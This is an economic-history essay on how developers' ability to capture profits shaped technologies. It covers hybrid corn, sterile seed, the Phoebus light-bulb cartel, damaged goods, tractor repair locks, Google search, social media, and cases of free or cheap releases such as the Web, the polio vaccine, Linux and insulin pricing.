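Henry A. Wallace, who founded Pioneer in 1926, also helped to direct public research. He edited *Wallaces' Farmer*, the leading farm magazine of the time, and in 1920 persuaded Iowa's state agronomist to begin the yield trials. In 1924 he sold his first hybrid seed for about $52 a bushel. Berlan and Lewontin estimated that he took in $840 from one acre of seed that had probably cost less than $100 to grow, and noted that both parent lines came from publicly supported breeding.

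His father, Henry C. Wallace, was Secretary of Agriculture from 1921 to 1924. According to Berlan and Lewontin, the son advised him to drop the department's traditional corn breeding, and the department then hired East's former students and increased funding for hybrids tenfold.

Franklin Roosevelt gave Henry A. Wallace the same cabinet post in 1933, and Wallace kept his financial interest in the seed company. He devoted the department's widely distributed 1936 yearbook to plant and animal breeding. Its article on corn had a headline promising yield gains of up to 35%, nearly four times the average gain in the Iowa trials. Sutch calls the conflict of interest glaring by today's standards. Wallace was also running a programme that destroyed crops and cut acreage to raise farm prices, so the department was promoting higher yields while also trying to reduce output.

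The public laboratories' preference for hybrids would normally be evidence that hybrids were not chosen for commercial reasons. That evidence is weaker here because the Wallace family influenced the public programme and also stood to profit from it. Henry A. Wallace may still have been sincere, since he was making hybrids by hand in 1912, long before he had a company to sell them.

The public programme also competed with the companies. A hybrid bred by the Iowa station and the USDA won the 1934 trophy in the Iowa trials, yielding 30% more than the best open-pollinated strain in the south of the state. In Missouri, Sprague told farmers who wanted to produce hybrid seed for sale that they could buy single-cross seed and make only the final cross themselves. They still had to pull tassels, but needed one isolated plot instead of seven.

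### Returns, droughts and reinvested profits

The economist Zvi Griliches, whose studies in the 1950s made hybrid corn a standard example of how innovations spread, estimated that research on it returned at least 700% a year to society. Berlan and Lewontin replied that Griliches had assumed that hybrids raised yields, and so credited them with gains that other breeding might have produced. Even if half of the gain would have happened anyway, the return would still be about 350% a year, so the research could still have been worth doing. But a high return on hybrids does not show that the same money would have earned less if breeders had spent it on mass selection.

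Griliches was right that the hybrids outyielded the open-pollinated corn of their day. Meyers and Rhode found records in Griliches's unpublished papers of farms that grew both kinds between 1939 and 1953. On these farms, the hybrids yielded 6 more bushels an acre. The gap between district averages was wider, at 10.8 bushels from 1937 to 1941, but this may be because farmers with better land switched first, a problem that same-farm comparisons avoid.

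Sutch argues that drought finally persuaded farmers to plant hybrid corn. In 1934 and 1936, Iowa farmers left 30 to 40% of their corn acreage unharvested. The president of one seed company recalled that hybrids in many parts of the state yielded about twice as much as other corn in 1936. In 1937, the share of corn acreage planted with hybrids rose by 21 percentage points in Iowa and 22 in Illinois. Sutch also found that, among 44 Corn Belt districts, those with bigger losses in 1936 tended to switch to hybrids sooner.

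The evidence that hybrids resisted drought comes mainly from Iowa. In trials there, Meyers and Rhode found that extreme drought raised the hybrids' advantage by 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on the statistical method. They found no such effect across the wider region, although most of the regional records begin in 1939 and miss the two worst droughts. Adoption also jumped by 18 points in Ohio, where the drought had been much milder, and Sprague wrote that the droughts had held hybrids back in Missouri. Farmers in different states evidently had different reasons for switching.

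Seed sales funded research. Pioneer sold 40,586 bushels for the 1937 crop, more than double its earlier level, and Wallace claimed that the company spent more on corn research than the USDA and the state stations together. The main argument for letting breeders charge every year is that the purchases that made farmers dependent also paid for the next improvement. In the Iowa trials, the hybrids' average advantage rose from 9.3% before the droughts to 16.1% in 1937–39.

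That first improvement came too soon for the new profits to have caused it, because breeders needed several years to inbreed lines and more years to test the crosses. Most of it must have come from earlier public and private work. Donald Duvick, a breeder who spent his career at Pioneer, thought companies probably could not have succeeded at the start without inbred lines from the public stations.

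Profits are a more plausible explanation for the decades that followed. In 1989 and 1990, Duvick planted 41 Pioneer hybrids released between 1934 and 1989 in central Iowa, alongside Reid's Yellow Dent, the best-known open-pollinated variety. Yield rose by about 1.16 bushels an acre for each later year of release, or about 64 bushels over the period. All the varieties grew in the same seasons and soil, so the gain came from breeding rather than better weather or farming. Duvick could not include an open-pollinated variety that had received 55 years of equal breeding effort, because none existed.

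Competition seems to have limited what Pioneer and the other companies could charge. Meyers and Rhode report that hybrid seed cost about 3.5 times as much as open-pollinated seed in the late 1930s and about 1.8 times as much by the mid-1950s. By 1986, according to Berlan and Lewontin, a bushel of seed that cost about $15 to produce sold for $70 to $80. They called the profits staggering, but the gap between cost and price also paid for research, field tests, advertising and salesmen. Without the companies' accounts, nobody can tell how much of that gap was extraction.

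### What repeated selection might have achieved

Open-pollinated corn had been poorly selected for years before it competed with hybrids. Around 1900, judges at corn shows rewarded handsome ears, and Marcus describes an official standard that covered even the corn's "cheerfulness". Berlan and Lewontin say that selecting for looks reduced yields. If so, breeders who selected for yield could raise it easily.

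Farmers could have raised yields by planting the best existing corn. *Contributions of Corn Yield Tests* describes a three-year comparison of 120 farmers' samples in which the ten best yielded about 4 bushels an acre more than the average. An average Iowa farmer gained about as much by switching to an early hybrid, but could have replanted seed from the better open-pollinated corn for free. Part of the 4-bushel advantage was probably luck, since samples picked for high yields tend to do worse when tested again.

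Further west, mass-selected corn held up well against the first hybrids. *Hybrid Corn* (Hume and Franzke, 1936) reports a trial at Brookings, South Dakota, that compared three local hybrids with a mass-selected variety over five dry years. The best hybrid averaged 19.5 bushels an acre and the mass-selected variety 16.7, but the mass-selected variety came first in 1933 and 1935. In a larger trial at Beresford in 1935, one mass-selected variety finished fourth out of 25 and another finished last. The margin of error was wide, so neither trial settles which method was better.

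Mass selection raised corn yields once breeders tested it properly. At the University of Nebraska in the 1950s, C. O. Gardner divided a field of an open-pollinated variety into small squares and chose the best plants within each, so that the selected plants would not all come from a patch of rich soil. In 1961 he reported that yield had risen by nearly 4% a year over the first few generations. At that rate, selection could have matched the early hybrids' 9.3% advantage within three years. It is much less certain that selection could have kept pace with hybrids for half a century, because the first gains are usually the easiest.

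However, selection and hybrid breeding were largely complementary. Breeders at Iowa State used repeated selection to improve a population that Sprague had assembled from 16 inbred lines. From it they developed B73, which was released in 1972 and became a parent of many leading commercial hybrids. An improved population provides better lines to cross, so hybrids bred from it would probably still have outyielded it.

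Saved seed could still have been the better choice for farmers even if it yielded slightly less than the hybrid. At the Depression prices above, fresh hybrid seed cost the equivalent of 2.7 bushels an acre, so on a 40-bushel crop, a farmer would have been better off with saved seed if its yield came within about 7% of the hybrid's.

Breeders could also compromise with a "synthetic" variety, made by mixing many inbred lines. With 16 lines instead of four, the chance that both copies of a gene come from the same line falls from a quarter to a sixteenth. In the earlier example, replanting would then reduce the yield by 2 bushels an acre instead of 8. But a breeder who needs 16 lines cannot use only the best four. Sprague wrote in 1939 that such mixtures had received little attention. He expected them to beat open-pollinated corn, but by much less than a good double cross would.

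Early hybrids were an improvement, but breeders neglected cheaper alternatives that might have given farmers much of the same benefit. The history of corn supports the claim that how much of a method's profits developers could capture affected which methods received research, but it does not show that farmers would have been better off without hybrids.

### Wheat and the right to save seed

Farmers grow almost all wheat from non-hybrid seed. Wheat normally pollinates itself, so saved seed produces plants like their parents, and hybrid wheat has generally cost too much to produce. Berlan and Lewontin calculated that between 1937 and 1945, as hybrids spread across the Corn Belt, wheat yields rose by 4.4% a year and corn yields by only 2.8%. Sutch found that yields of cotton, potatoes, oats, barley and tobacco also began to climb in the mid-1930s, and pointed to cheap synthetic fertiliser as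 the common cause.

Large yield gains did not require hybrid seed. But nine years that begin just after a drought are a poor basis for comparing crops, and corn gained more over a longer period. American corn yields rose more than fivefold between the years before 1936 and 2000–02, while wheat yields roughly tripled. Greater private investment in corn may explain part of the difference. The two plants also respond differently to fertiliser and crowding, and American farmers grow much of their wheat on drier land, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of seed companies being able to charge farmers every year.

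Legislators can give breeders some of the protection that hybrids provide. American and European breeders had asked for this since 1885, and their favourite example was Ephraim Bull, who bred the Concord grape and died poor while others made fortunes from it. The US Plant Patent Act of 1930 covered plants that growers multiply from cuttings or grafts, which excluded grain. In 1970 the Plant Variety Protection Act gave breeders of seed crops the exclusive right to sell a new variety for a fixed period, but let farmers replant what they had harvested. This right stops rival companies from copying a variety, but it earns the breeder less than a hybrid would, because farmers can buy the seed once and then save their own.

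Sterile seed would have prevented farmers from saving seed to replant. In 1998 the cotton-seed company Delta and Pine Land and the USDA obtained a patent on a method that opponents named "Terminator". The plant carries a gene for a toxin that acts late in a seed's development, and a stretch of DNA that blocks the gene. Before selling the seed, the company treats it with a chemical that activates an enzyme, which cuts out the block. The farmer's crop grows normally, but the toxin kills the embryos in the seeds it produces.

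Hybrid corn gives farmers a higher yield as well as a reason to buy seed again, while seed sterility gives them only the reason to buy again. Sterility is close to a pure case of a maker spending money to make a product harder to share. Its defenders argued that it would attract private research to crops such as wheat. Farmers with other good seed to choose from would have bought sterile seed only if that research raised their yields enough to cover the yearly cost, but farmers without that choice would have had less protection.

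After protests by farmers' groups and development organisations, Monsanto, which was trying to buy Delta and Pine Land, promised in 1999 not to commercialise sterile seed, and no company has sold it. Monsanto still had legal means to stop farmers from saving seed. It already sold fertile, patented soybeans under contracts that barred farmers from replanting their harvest, and in *Bowman v. Monsanto* (2013) the US Supreme Court held that planting the harvested beans without permission infringed the patent.

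## Product histories: light bulbs, tractor repair and search engines

Sterile seed never reached farmers, but other companies have spent money to make products do less and then sold them. Light bulbs are the best-known example. Three things matter in each case below: what the company restricted, who gained, and whether users had any reason to prefer the restricted version.

### The Phoebus light-bulb cartel

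In December 1924, the world's leading bulb makers met in Geneva and founded Phoebus, a cartel (a group of competitors who agree to limit competition). Members included Osram in Germany, Philips in the Netherlands and Tungsram in Hungary. The American company General Electric (GE) took part through foreign subsidiaries. According to van Gompel's *Light Bulb*, Phoebus regulated prices, quality and sales quotas, and helped its members exchange patents and know-how. It operated until the Second World War.

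Krajewski (2014), in *Fehler-Planungen*, used the Phoebus cartel's surviving correspondence to trace its rule on bulb life. In 1925 a committee set the life of a bulb at 1,000 hours, when 1,500 to 2,000 had been usual. Conversable Economist's *The Light Bulb Cartel and Planned Obsolescence* quotes a second article by Krajewski on how the cartel enforced this. Each factory regularly sent samples to a laboratory in Switzerland and paid a fine if its bulbs lasted longer or shorter than the standard. Allen (2017) describes a 1929 table that listed the fines for long-lasting bulbs in Swiss francs. The average life of a standard bulb fell by a third, from 1,800 hours in 1926 to 1,205 in 1933–34.

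Some members tried to get round the rule with bulbs made for a higher voltage than their customers had, which burn cooler and last longer. Anton Philips, the head of Philips, complained to a GE executive that this was "a very dangerous practice" that hurt the members' total turnover, after all their efforts "to emerge from a period of long life lamps". Hirshleifer (1971) later argued, in line with Peter Swan's reasoning on durability, that a monopolist would profit from selling better bulbs, although Philips evidently expected the opposite.

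In their defence, the makers argued that longer-lasting bulbs waste electricity, and the physics supports this. A bulb glows because current heats a thin tungsten wire. A hotter wire turns more of the electricity into visible light, but the tungsten also evaporates faster, so the wire breaks sooner. As a rule of thumb, a bulb's life is inversely proportional to the seventh power of its light per watt. A bulb that lasts 2.5 times as long therefore gives about 12% less light from the same power.

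Suppose a 60-watt bulb lasts 1,000 hours. An equally bright bulb that lasted 2,500 hours would need about 68 watts. Over 1,000 hours, it would use an extra 8.4 kilowatt-hours of electricity and save the household 0.6 of a bulb. If both kinds cost the same, the long-life bulb is cheaper overall only when a bulb costs more than 14 kilowatt-hours of electricity (8.4 ÷ 0.6). American households paid about 6 cents a kilowatt-hour around 1930, so a bulb would have had to cost more than 84 cents for the long-life kind to save money. An ordinary bulb cost less than half that. Kay (1999), in *Shedding light on the limits to innovation*, adds that long-life bulbs also cost more to buy.

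Most households therefore had good reason to prefer the 1,000-hour bulb. The main exceptions were people with bulbs in hard-to-reach places. *Incandescent Light Bulb Lifetime* notes that makers sold 2,500-hour bulbs for such places but few people bought them, and that nearly all ordinary bulbs kept the 1,000-hour design long after the cartel ended.

### What official inquiries found about bulb life

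The UK's Monopolies and Restrictive Practices Commission examined the charge against Phoebus in its *Report on the Supply of Electric Lamps* (1951). The encyclopedia article *Phoebus cartel* quotes its statement that ordinary bulbs had "a minimum life of 1,000 hours" on average, both before the cartel and afterwards. In a longer excerpt in an archived version of the article, the Commission reasoned that no single life could suit every customer. Britain's standards institution, its electricity authority and most bulb makers all considered 1,000 hours the best compromise, and nobody had offered evidence otherwise. It therefore dismissed the allegation "as misconceived".

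The electricity authority's opinion deserves some weight, because it would have sold more power if customers had used long-life bulbs. The Commission's account is also consistent with Krajewski's figures. A factory can meet a 1,000-hour minimum with bulbs that last 1,800 hours, but Phoebus also made 1,000 hours a maximum by fining factories whose bulbs lasted longer.

A US court was harsher about GE, ruling that it had broken antitrust law. *United States v. General Electric Co* (Forman, 1949) sets out the government's charges, which included a licence under which a rival paid a 1% royalty on its sales up to a quota and 30% on anything above it. The court accepted that a bulb's life depends on how brightly it burns, but found that GE had the power to set bulb life for the whole American industry and had done so mainly for profit.

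The British inquiry also found much to criticise, according to a minister's summary of its report in Hansard (1951), the official record of Parliament. Members of the British makers' association supplied about 60% of the country's bulbs. They fixed common prices, penalised members who outgrew their quotas, and stopped wholesalers who carried their bulbs from selling anyone else's. Their prices and profits before the war were "unduly high". The Spectator's *E Luce Luceillum* (1951) noted that the association also vetoed bulbs that lasted longer than a specified time.

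In 1968, a second British inquiry judged the industry's performance satisfactory and its prices reasonable (Hansard, 1968). A minister told Parliament a few days later that the inquiry still hoped at least one maker would reconsider selling long-life bulbs to the public (Hansard). One MP claimed the report showed that makers could double a bulb's life at no extra cost (Hansard, *long life electric lamps*). Even if making the bulbs cost no more, customers would still have paid for the extra electricity.

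The popular charge against Phoebus is therefore partly right. The makers did shorten the lives of their bulbs, and at least one of their leaders cared about the effect on sales. But the shorter-lived bulb was probably the cheaper way for most people to light a room. The harm to customers from high prices and less choice is clearer. The cartel's fines are hard to explain if customers would have chosen 1,000-hour bulbs anyway, unless people noticed how long a bulb lasted but overlooked the electricity it wasted.

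### Products made worse so that they can sell at two prices

In 1990 IBM introduced the LaserPrinter E, a cheaper version of an existingockup printer that printed five pages a minute instead of ten. The two machines were nearly identical, but IBM had added chips to the E that made it pause, so the slower printer cost slightly more to make. *Damaged Goods* (Deneckere and McAfee, 1996) uses it as an example of manufacturers intentionally damaging some of their output so that they can charge customers different prices. *Pricing Damaged Goods* (McAfee, 2007) gives the example of a DVD player that Sharp sold with one of its controls hidden.

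Suppose printers cost nothing to make, and a fast one is worth 100 to a business and 40 to a household. A slow one is worth 50 to a business, which prints a lot, and 35 to a household, which hardly notices the delay. If the maker sells the slow printer for 35, a business could buy one and be 15 better off, so the maker can charge no more than 85 for the fast one.

| Customers | Printers on sale | Prices | Revenue | Consumer surplus |
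|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 businesses, 40 households | Fast only | 100 | 6,000 | 0 |
| 60 businesses, 40 households | Fast and slow | 85 and 35 | 6,500 | 900 |
| 30 businesses, 70 households | Fast only | 40 | 4,000 | 1,800 |
| 30 businesses, 70 households | Fast and slow | 85 and 35 | 5,000 | 450 |

If there are 60 businesses, the maker of a fast printer earns the most by charging 100 and selling only to businesses. When it adds a slow printer, businesses pay 15 less for the fast one and households can buy a printer too. If the slow printer is priced just under 35, every buyer gains, and so does the maker. If there are only 30 businesses, the maker would have sold the fast printer to everyone for 40. Adding the slow one then more than doubles what businesses pay and leaves households with a worse machine.

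Every buyer therefore gains only if, without the damaged version, the maker would have set a price too high for the customers who now buy it, and if the damaged version appeals to the other customers enough that the maker has to lower the price of the good one. Deneckere and McAfee showed that this can happen. It is much harder to say whether it happened with IBM's printer, because we don't know what IBM would have charged for the fast model if it had never sold the slow one.

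McAfee proved that damaging a product is unprofitable when the damage removes the same proportion of its value for every customer. If the slow printer were worth half as much as the fast one to both businesses and households, the maker would have to sell it for 20 and cut the fast printer's price to 70. Its revenue would fall in both markets in the table.

### Software locks on tractor repair

A modern tractor contains many small computers. When one detects a fault, it can cut the engine's power until somebody clears the error, and some replacement parts won't work until a technician has registered them with the tractor's software. For years John Deere, the largest American maker of farm machinery, supplied its full repair software only to authorised dealers and sold farmers a version that did less. This scarcity was artificial, because another copy of the full version would have cost Deere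 almost nothing.

The restriction sends repair work to dealers, which can be expensive for a farmer whose combine stops mid-harvest. The campaign group US PIRG estimated in *Out to Pasture* (2023) that American farmers lose $3 billion a year to the resulting delays and pay an extra $1.2 billion for repairs. However, PIRG lobbies for repair laws, and it extrapolated the cost of delays from a survey of 53 farmers.

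Deere has defended the locks on grounds of safety and pollution. Some farmers would otherwise switch off emissions controls or raise the engine's power, which harms their neighbours and anyone who later buys the tractor. That is a reason to lock those settings, but a weaker reason to stop independent mechanics from using diagnostic software that dealers' mechanics can use. In February 2026, the US Environmental Protection Agency further weakened the pollution argument by stating that clean-air law allows farmers to override emissions controls temporarily to make a repair.

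If farmers knew what repairs would cost over a tractor's lifetime, a maker that overcharged for repairs would have to sell its tractors for less. The US Supreme Court considered this argument in *Eastman Kodak v. Image Technical Services* (1992), a case about photocopiers. It held that competition in selling machines does not automatically prevent a monopoly in repairing them. Buyers may not be able to work out the lifetime cost in advance, and existing owners may find it too expensive to switch.

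No court has yet applied that reasoning to Deere after a full trial. The Federal Trade Commission and two states sued the company in January 2025, alleging that it had illegally monopolised the repairs that require its full software. Deere denied it. In June 2025 the judge, taking the government's allegations as true for the sake of argument, refused to decide the case in Deere's favour before trial. Farmers had brought a separate class action. In April 2026 Deere agreed to settle it for $99 million and promised to make repair tools available for ten years, without a court finding that the company had broken the law.

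In 2023 Colorado passed the first state law requiring farm equipment manufacturers to provide owners and independent mechanics with the parts, manuals and software they need for repairs. It took effect in 2024. Federal copyright rules have allowed owners to bypass the software locks on their own tractors since 2015, but they don't allow anyone to sell farmers the tools to do it, so the permission is useless to most of them.

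### Search engines that depend on advertising

Google's founders warned about search advertising two years before the company began selling it. In *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine* (1998), Sergey Brin and Larry Page predicted that search engines funded by advertising would be "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of the consumers". When they searched for "cellular phone" on their prototype, the top result was a study of how phones distract drivers. They wrote that a company that took money from phone advertisers would find it hard to justify showing that page. They also pointed out that the better a search engine is, the fewer advertisements people need to find what they want.

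In a widely read essay of January 2023, the writer Cory Doctorow gave a general account of how platforms decline, which he called "enshittification". A platform first treats its users well, often at a loss, until they depend on it. It then favours advertisers or sellers at the users' expense. Once those businesses also depend on it, the platform takes as much as it can from everybody. He argues that corporate greed is not new, but that competition, regulation, compatible rival products and defiant employees restrain companies less than they used to.

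The account fits Facebook and Amazon fairly well, but it would be hard to disprove, because anyone can say that a platform that is still good is in the first stage. A firmer test is whether a platform can get worse without losing money, and the US government's case against Google produced evidence on that.

In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in the text advertisements that appear with search results. Mehta found that Google handled about 90% of American searches. In 2021 it had paid $26.3 billion for placements that included being the default search engine on other companies' phones and browsers. It had raised the price of text advertisements without any real fear of losing advertisers. In 2020, Google had studied the effect of making its search results significantly worse and concluded that it would not lose search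 revenue.

The 2020 study is strong evidence that Google had little financial reason to maintain search quality, but it doesn't show that Google lowered that quality. Mehta also found that Google had the best search engine in the industry, so most users had a reason to choose it even without the payments. In September 2025 he banned exclusive contracts and ordered Google to share some of its search data with rivals, but refused to make it sell its Chrome browser, partly because AI chatbots had begun to compete with search. Both sides appealed in early 2026.

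*Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2025), by Hunt Allcott and colleagues, reports an experiment that helps to separate preference for Google from inertia. When the researchers made Google users on desktop computers choose a search engine, the share using Microsoft's Bing rose by only 1.1 percentage points, which suggests that people wanted Google. But when they paid users to try Bing for two weeks, a third chose to keep it after the payments stopped. So some people preferred Google partly because they had never properly tried the alternative, and a choice screen alone does little to change that.

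### Whether social media users are trapped

Most social networks charge nothing and let almost anyone join. Critics complain that people keep using them without being better off. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott and three other economists paid randomly chosen American Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 elections. The typical user wanted about $100 to deactivate, which looks like a large consumer surplus for a free product. Yet the people who left reported being slightly happier, and many of them used Facebook less after the experiment.

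Habit may be part of the explanation. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song paid some people to reduce their phone use, and these people still used their phones less after the payments stopped. They also offered people a tool to limit their own screen time, and many used it. From these results they estimated that self-control problems account for 31% of the time people spend on social media. Many of these users apparently had not foreseen the habit, unlike the informed buyers in Jeremy Bulow's argument about addictive products.

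Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues tested another explanation in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), a study of more than 1,000 American college students. On average, students wanted $59 to give up TikTok for four weeks while everyone else stayed on it, and $47 to give up Instagram. But they were willing to pay $28 for everyone at their university, including themselves, to take a four-week break from TikTok, and $10 for the same break from Instagram.

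Each student had a reason to stay because the others did, although on average they would have preferred that nobody used the app. A standard measurement of consumer surplus would include the $59 but not the $28. The result may not hold for older people or for longer periods, and the students had never experienced the campus-wide break they were valuing. The result also doesn't mean that the companies planned the trap, since any product people use because their friends do could have the same effect. But a company that sells advertising earns more when people spend longer on its app, so it has little reason to help them leave.

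### How far these histories can go

These cases show that some firms pay to limit what a product does, and that they can profit from it. For Phoebus and Google, the evidence includes the companies' own letters and research, which are better evidence of motive than the results alone. Krajewski notes that deliberate weak points in products usually come to light only in exceptional circumstances, such as a lawsuit. This explains why books about planned obsolescence keep using the same few examples.

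The known cases are a poor guide to how often this happens, because they overrepresent striking examples and exclude companies that successfully hid the practice. Krajewski cites a 1982 OECD study that found no proof that manufacturers deliberately shortened product lives, but did find signs that they suppressed inventions that would have lengthened them, with the light bulb as its example. To estimate how common such practices are, researchers would need to choose a whole class of products or research projects before knowing how each one turned out.

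## Histories of technologies released freely or cheaply

Some of the most valuable technologies of the twentieth century reached the public free or at low cost, so powerful technologies do not always end up scarce. However, people remember these cases, like the light-bulb cartel, because they are striking, and forget the free releases that came to nothing. The claim about commercial selection covers what companies develop, so a vaccine that a charity paid for is an exception that does not refute it. Software that companies pay to develop and then give away is harder to reconcile with the claim.

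### The World Wide Web

Tim Berners-Lee proposed the Web in 1989 while working at CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory near Geneva. He recalled in *On the 25th anniversary of the web, let's keep it free* that a physics laboratory could not justify a general software project, so his manager let him work on it on the side. The European governments that fund CERN therefore paid for the Web without having made a decision to fund it.

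On 30 April 1993 CERN gave up all its rights in the Web's basic software. CERN Courier's *CERN's ultimate act of openness* (2019) traces the decision to the laboratory's founding convention, which required it to make its results "generally available". Berners-Lee also opposed charging, explaining in The Guardian's *Why I gave the world wide web away for free* (2025) that the Web could only have everything on it if everyone was able and willing to use it, which ruled out a fee for each search or upload.

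The University of Minnesota released Gopher, a rival to the Web, in 1991. Gopher arranged documents in menus and was far more popular than the Web at the start of 1993. Early that year the university, which was cutting budgets, announced that businesses would have to pay hundreds or thousands of dollars for a licence. Many users had contributed code for free and felt betrayed. One of Gopher's programmers says in MinnPost's *The rise and fall of the Gopher protocol* (2016) that the fee "socially killed Gopher". According to The History of the Web, IBM declared that it would not support any protocol with a restrictive licence.

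The fee was one difference between Gopher and the Web, but Mosaic, the first popular Web browser, also appeared in the same months and showed pictures within the text. According to CERN, the Web had more than 500 servers by late 1993 and carried 1% of internet traffic, up from 0.002% in January. Lee, in *Where Have all the Gophers Gone?*, reports that Gopher traffic still grew about elevenfold in 1993 and began to fall only in the second half of 1994, more than a year after the fee announcement. The fee probably hurt Gopher, but nobody can say how much of the Web's victory came from being free.

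CERN soon saw that a company could alter its public-domain software and sell the result as its own. So in November 1994 it kept the copyright in a new version and gave everyone a permanent free licence. Smith and Flückiger, in *Licensing the Web*, concede that even this licence let people release altered versions on other terms. Patents were another risk, because a company could help write a Web standard and then charge everyone who followed it. Roselli (2023), in *WWW Project Turns 30*, notes that the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets the standards, adopted a patent policy in 2003. The policy commits the companies involved to license their essential patents without royalties.

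### The polio vaccine

In 1955 the broadcaster Edward R. Murrow asked Jonas Salk who owned the patent on his polio vaccine, the first effective one. Salk replied that the people did, and asked, "Could you patent the sun?"

Lawyers for the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, the charity that sponsored Salk's research, had considered a patent. They concluded that the vaccine was too close to earlier work to qualify, according to Robert Cook-Deegan of Duke University, quoted in Why Evolution Is True (2014). An article on SBS suggests that the charity would probably have used a patent only to stop companies from making poor copies. That was a reasonable worry, since in April 1955 one manufacturer, Cutter Laboratories, sold batches containing live virus, which paralysed about 200 people and killed ten.

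The charity that funded Jonas Salk's polio vaccine had no development costs to recover from sales. Millions of small donations and public health budgets had already paid for most of the work, according to the Los Angeles Times' *On Jonas Salk's 100th birthday, a celebration of his polio vaccine* (2014). Several drug companies then made the vaccine for profit, and none could exclude the others. This did not guarantee competition. In 1958 the US government charged five of them with fixing prices, although a court acquitted them.

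American polio cases fell from about 38,000 in 1954 to about 5,500 in 1957, before doctors had a second, oral vaccine. Polio had disappeared from North America by 1994, according to USC's *Day at Night*.

### IR8 rice

Unlike hybrid corn, which gave breeders a yearly sale, IR8 rice was developed by breeders who weren't selling seed. The Ford and Rockefeller foundations set up the International Rice Research Institute in the Philippines in 1960, according to its magazine, Rice Today. Traditional tropical rice had long, weak stems. When farmers fertilised it, the plants grew heavy and fell over, and much of the grain was lost. The institute bred a short variety that stayed upright and released it as IR8 in 1966.

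Rice, like wheat, mostly pollinates itself, so farmers could replant their harvest or pass it to neighbours. According to Rice Today, an Indian farmer, Subba Rao, supervised the growing of IR8 seed on about 2,000 hectares in 1967 under government instructions, and the variety then spread across the country.

*India's Cup of Rice Runneth Over*, in Live History India, reports that yields rose from 1–2 tonnes a hectare to 4–5. The magazine also carried an early estimate that Filipino farmers had gained US$15 million in net profit. Some of these gains came from fertiliser and irrigation rather than the seed, and the profit estimate comes from the institute that bred it. The design was sound, though, as short rice was already growing in mainland China, largely unknown to the rest of the world (Hargrove and Coffman 2006, *Breeding History*).

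### Linux and the companies that pay for it

Linus Torvalds began writing Linux as a student in Helsinki in 1991. It is a kernel, the core program that lets other software use a computer's hardware. All of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers have run it since 2017. Linux has a copyleft licence, which requires anyone who distributes an altered version to publish the source code on the same terms. The licence also allows companies to sell Linux, as long as they let their customers copy it.

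Companies do most of the development of the Linux kernel. An older Linux Foundation report counted contributors from more than 1,300 companies over 11 years and found that unpaid developers were in slow decline. Participation has kept growing. *Development statistics for 6.19* (Corbet, 2026) counted a record 2,141 developers and 14,344 changes in that release.

The companies pay for Linux because it makes the products they sell more valuable. Suppose customers will pay up to $1,000 for a server with an operating system. If the operating system costs $200, the server's maker can charge no more than $800. If it is free, the maker can charge up to $1,000. A company that sells 10,000 servers a year could therefore gain as much as $2 million, and might sensibly spend $1 million on software that its rivals can also use. It earns nothing from the software alone, but it can capture some of the software's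 value through server sales. Customers keep the saving only if server makers compete on price.

Each company would still prefer the others to pay. Oracle quotes Corbet as saying that many companies support work on Linux, but fewer put resources into "the core code that everybody uses". Oracle has an interest in making this point, because it then ranks itself as the top contributor to that core.

### How insulin became expensive

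Before insulin, children with type 1 diabetes usually died within a year or two. Frederick Banting, Charles Best, James Collip and their colleagues isolated insulin at the University of Toronto in 1921–22, but struggled to produce it in large batches. After a shortage in the spring of 1922, they proposed to patent the process and hand the patent to the university, according to the University of Toronto's *The Manufacture of Insulin*. Banting, Best and Collip sold their rights for $1 each, according to *Health News Digest*.

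The university used its patent to keep insulin available. It held the patent in 25 countries and set up a committee to control the drug's quality and prevent a monopoly, according to *Patenting in the public interest*. But in 1923 it allowed drug companies to patent any improvements they made.

Insulin improved substantially over the twentieth century. Lab Online's *Why is there no generic insulin?* (2015) describes the long-acting versions of the 1930s and 1940s, which let most patients take one injection a day. Human insulin from genetically engineered microbes followed in the 1980s, and versions that act faster or more steadily arrived in the 1990s. Companies also withdrew older products, and insulin from animals had left the American market by 2006. By the time the patents on one version expired, doctors had usually moved on to the next. Greene and Riggs's *Why Is There No Generic Insulin?*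 (2015) pointed out that six million Americans were taking a drug discovered in 1921 that was still available only under brand names.

Regulation and manufacturing also discouraged copies. Insulin is a protein that living cells produce, so a rival's version is similar to the original but may not be identical, and testing it costs more than testing an ordinary generic pill. Riggs told KQED that such copies might lower prices by 40%, compared with 80% for many generics.

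Eli Lilly, Novo Nordisk and Sanofi dominated the insulin market. The list price of a vial of Lilly's Humalog rose from $21 in 1996 to about $275 two decades later, although it was the same drug. Riggs told Medical Xpress that some patients stopped taking their insulin because they could not afford it. Walmart sold older human insulin for about $25 a vial, but it acts less predictably and patients need medical advice to switch.

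The research institute RAND found that makers charged an average of $98.70 for a standard unit of insulin in the United States in 2018 and $12.00 in Canada. Patents alone cannot explain the American price, because the same companies sold the same products for much less elsewhere. Governments in most other rich countries negotiate or limit drug prices, and the American government did neither for most patients.

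RAND's figures leave out the large rebates that drug makers paid to pharmacy benefit managers, the companies American insurers hire to decide which drugs to cover. The managers favoured makers that offered bigger rebates. A US Senate committee reported in 2021 that Sanofi's rebates to one manager had grown from 2–4% in 2013 to as much as 56% in 2018. Makers could raise the list price and return much of the increase to the managers, while uninsured patients paid the full list price. But even if rebates had halved the American price, it would still have been four times Canada's.

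In March 2023 all three companies announced cuts of 70% or more in the list prices of widely used insulins. Congress had just capped insulin payments at $35 a month for patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans. It had also changed the rules for Medicaid, which covers poorer Americans, so that from January 2024 a company that had raised a drug's price much faster than inflation could owe Medicaid more in rebates than the drug's full price. Copies had also begun to reach pharmacies.

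The makers kept selling insulin after they cut its list prices, so the old prices were far above what they needed to supply it. That is good evidence of extraction from the patients who had paid those prices. It is weaker evidence about the makers' overall profits, because they had already given back much of the price increase through rebates.

### Tim Wu's cycle and the Web

In *The Master Switch* (2010), the legal scholar Tim Wu argued that the telephone, radio, film and computing industries had gone through the same "Cycle". In his account, a new medium starts out open to amateurs and small firms. Customers then tire of its unreliability, and a powerful company takes control, often with government help. The medium stays closed until another invention disrupts it.

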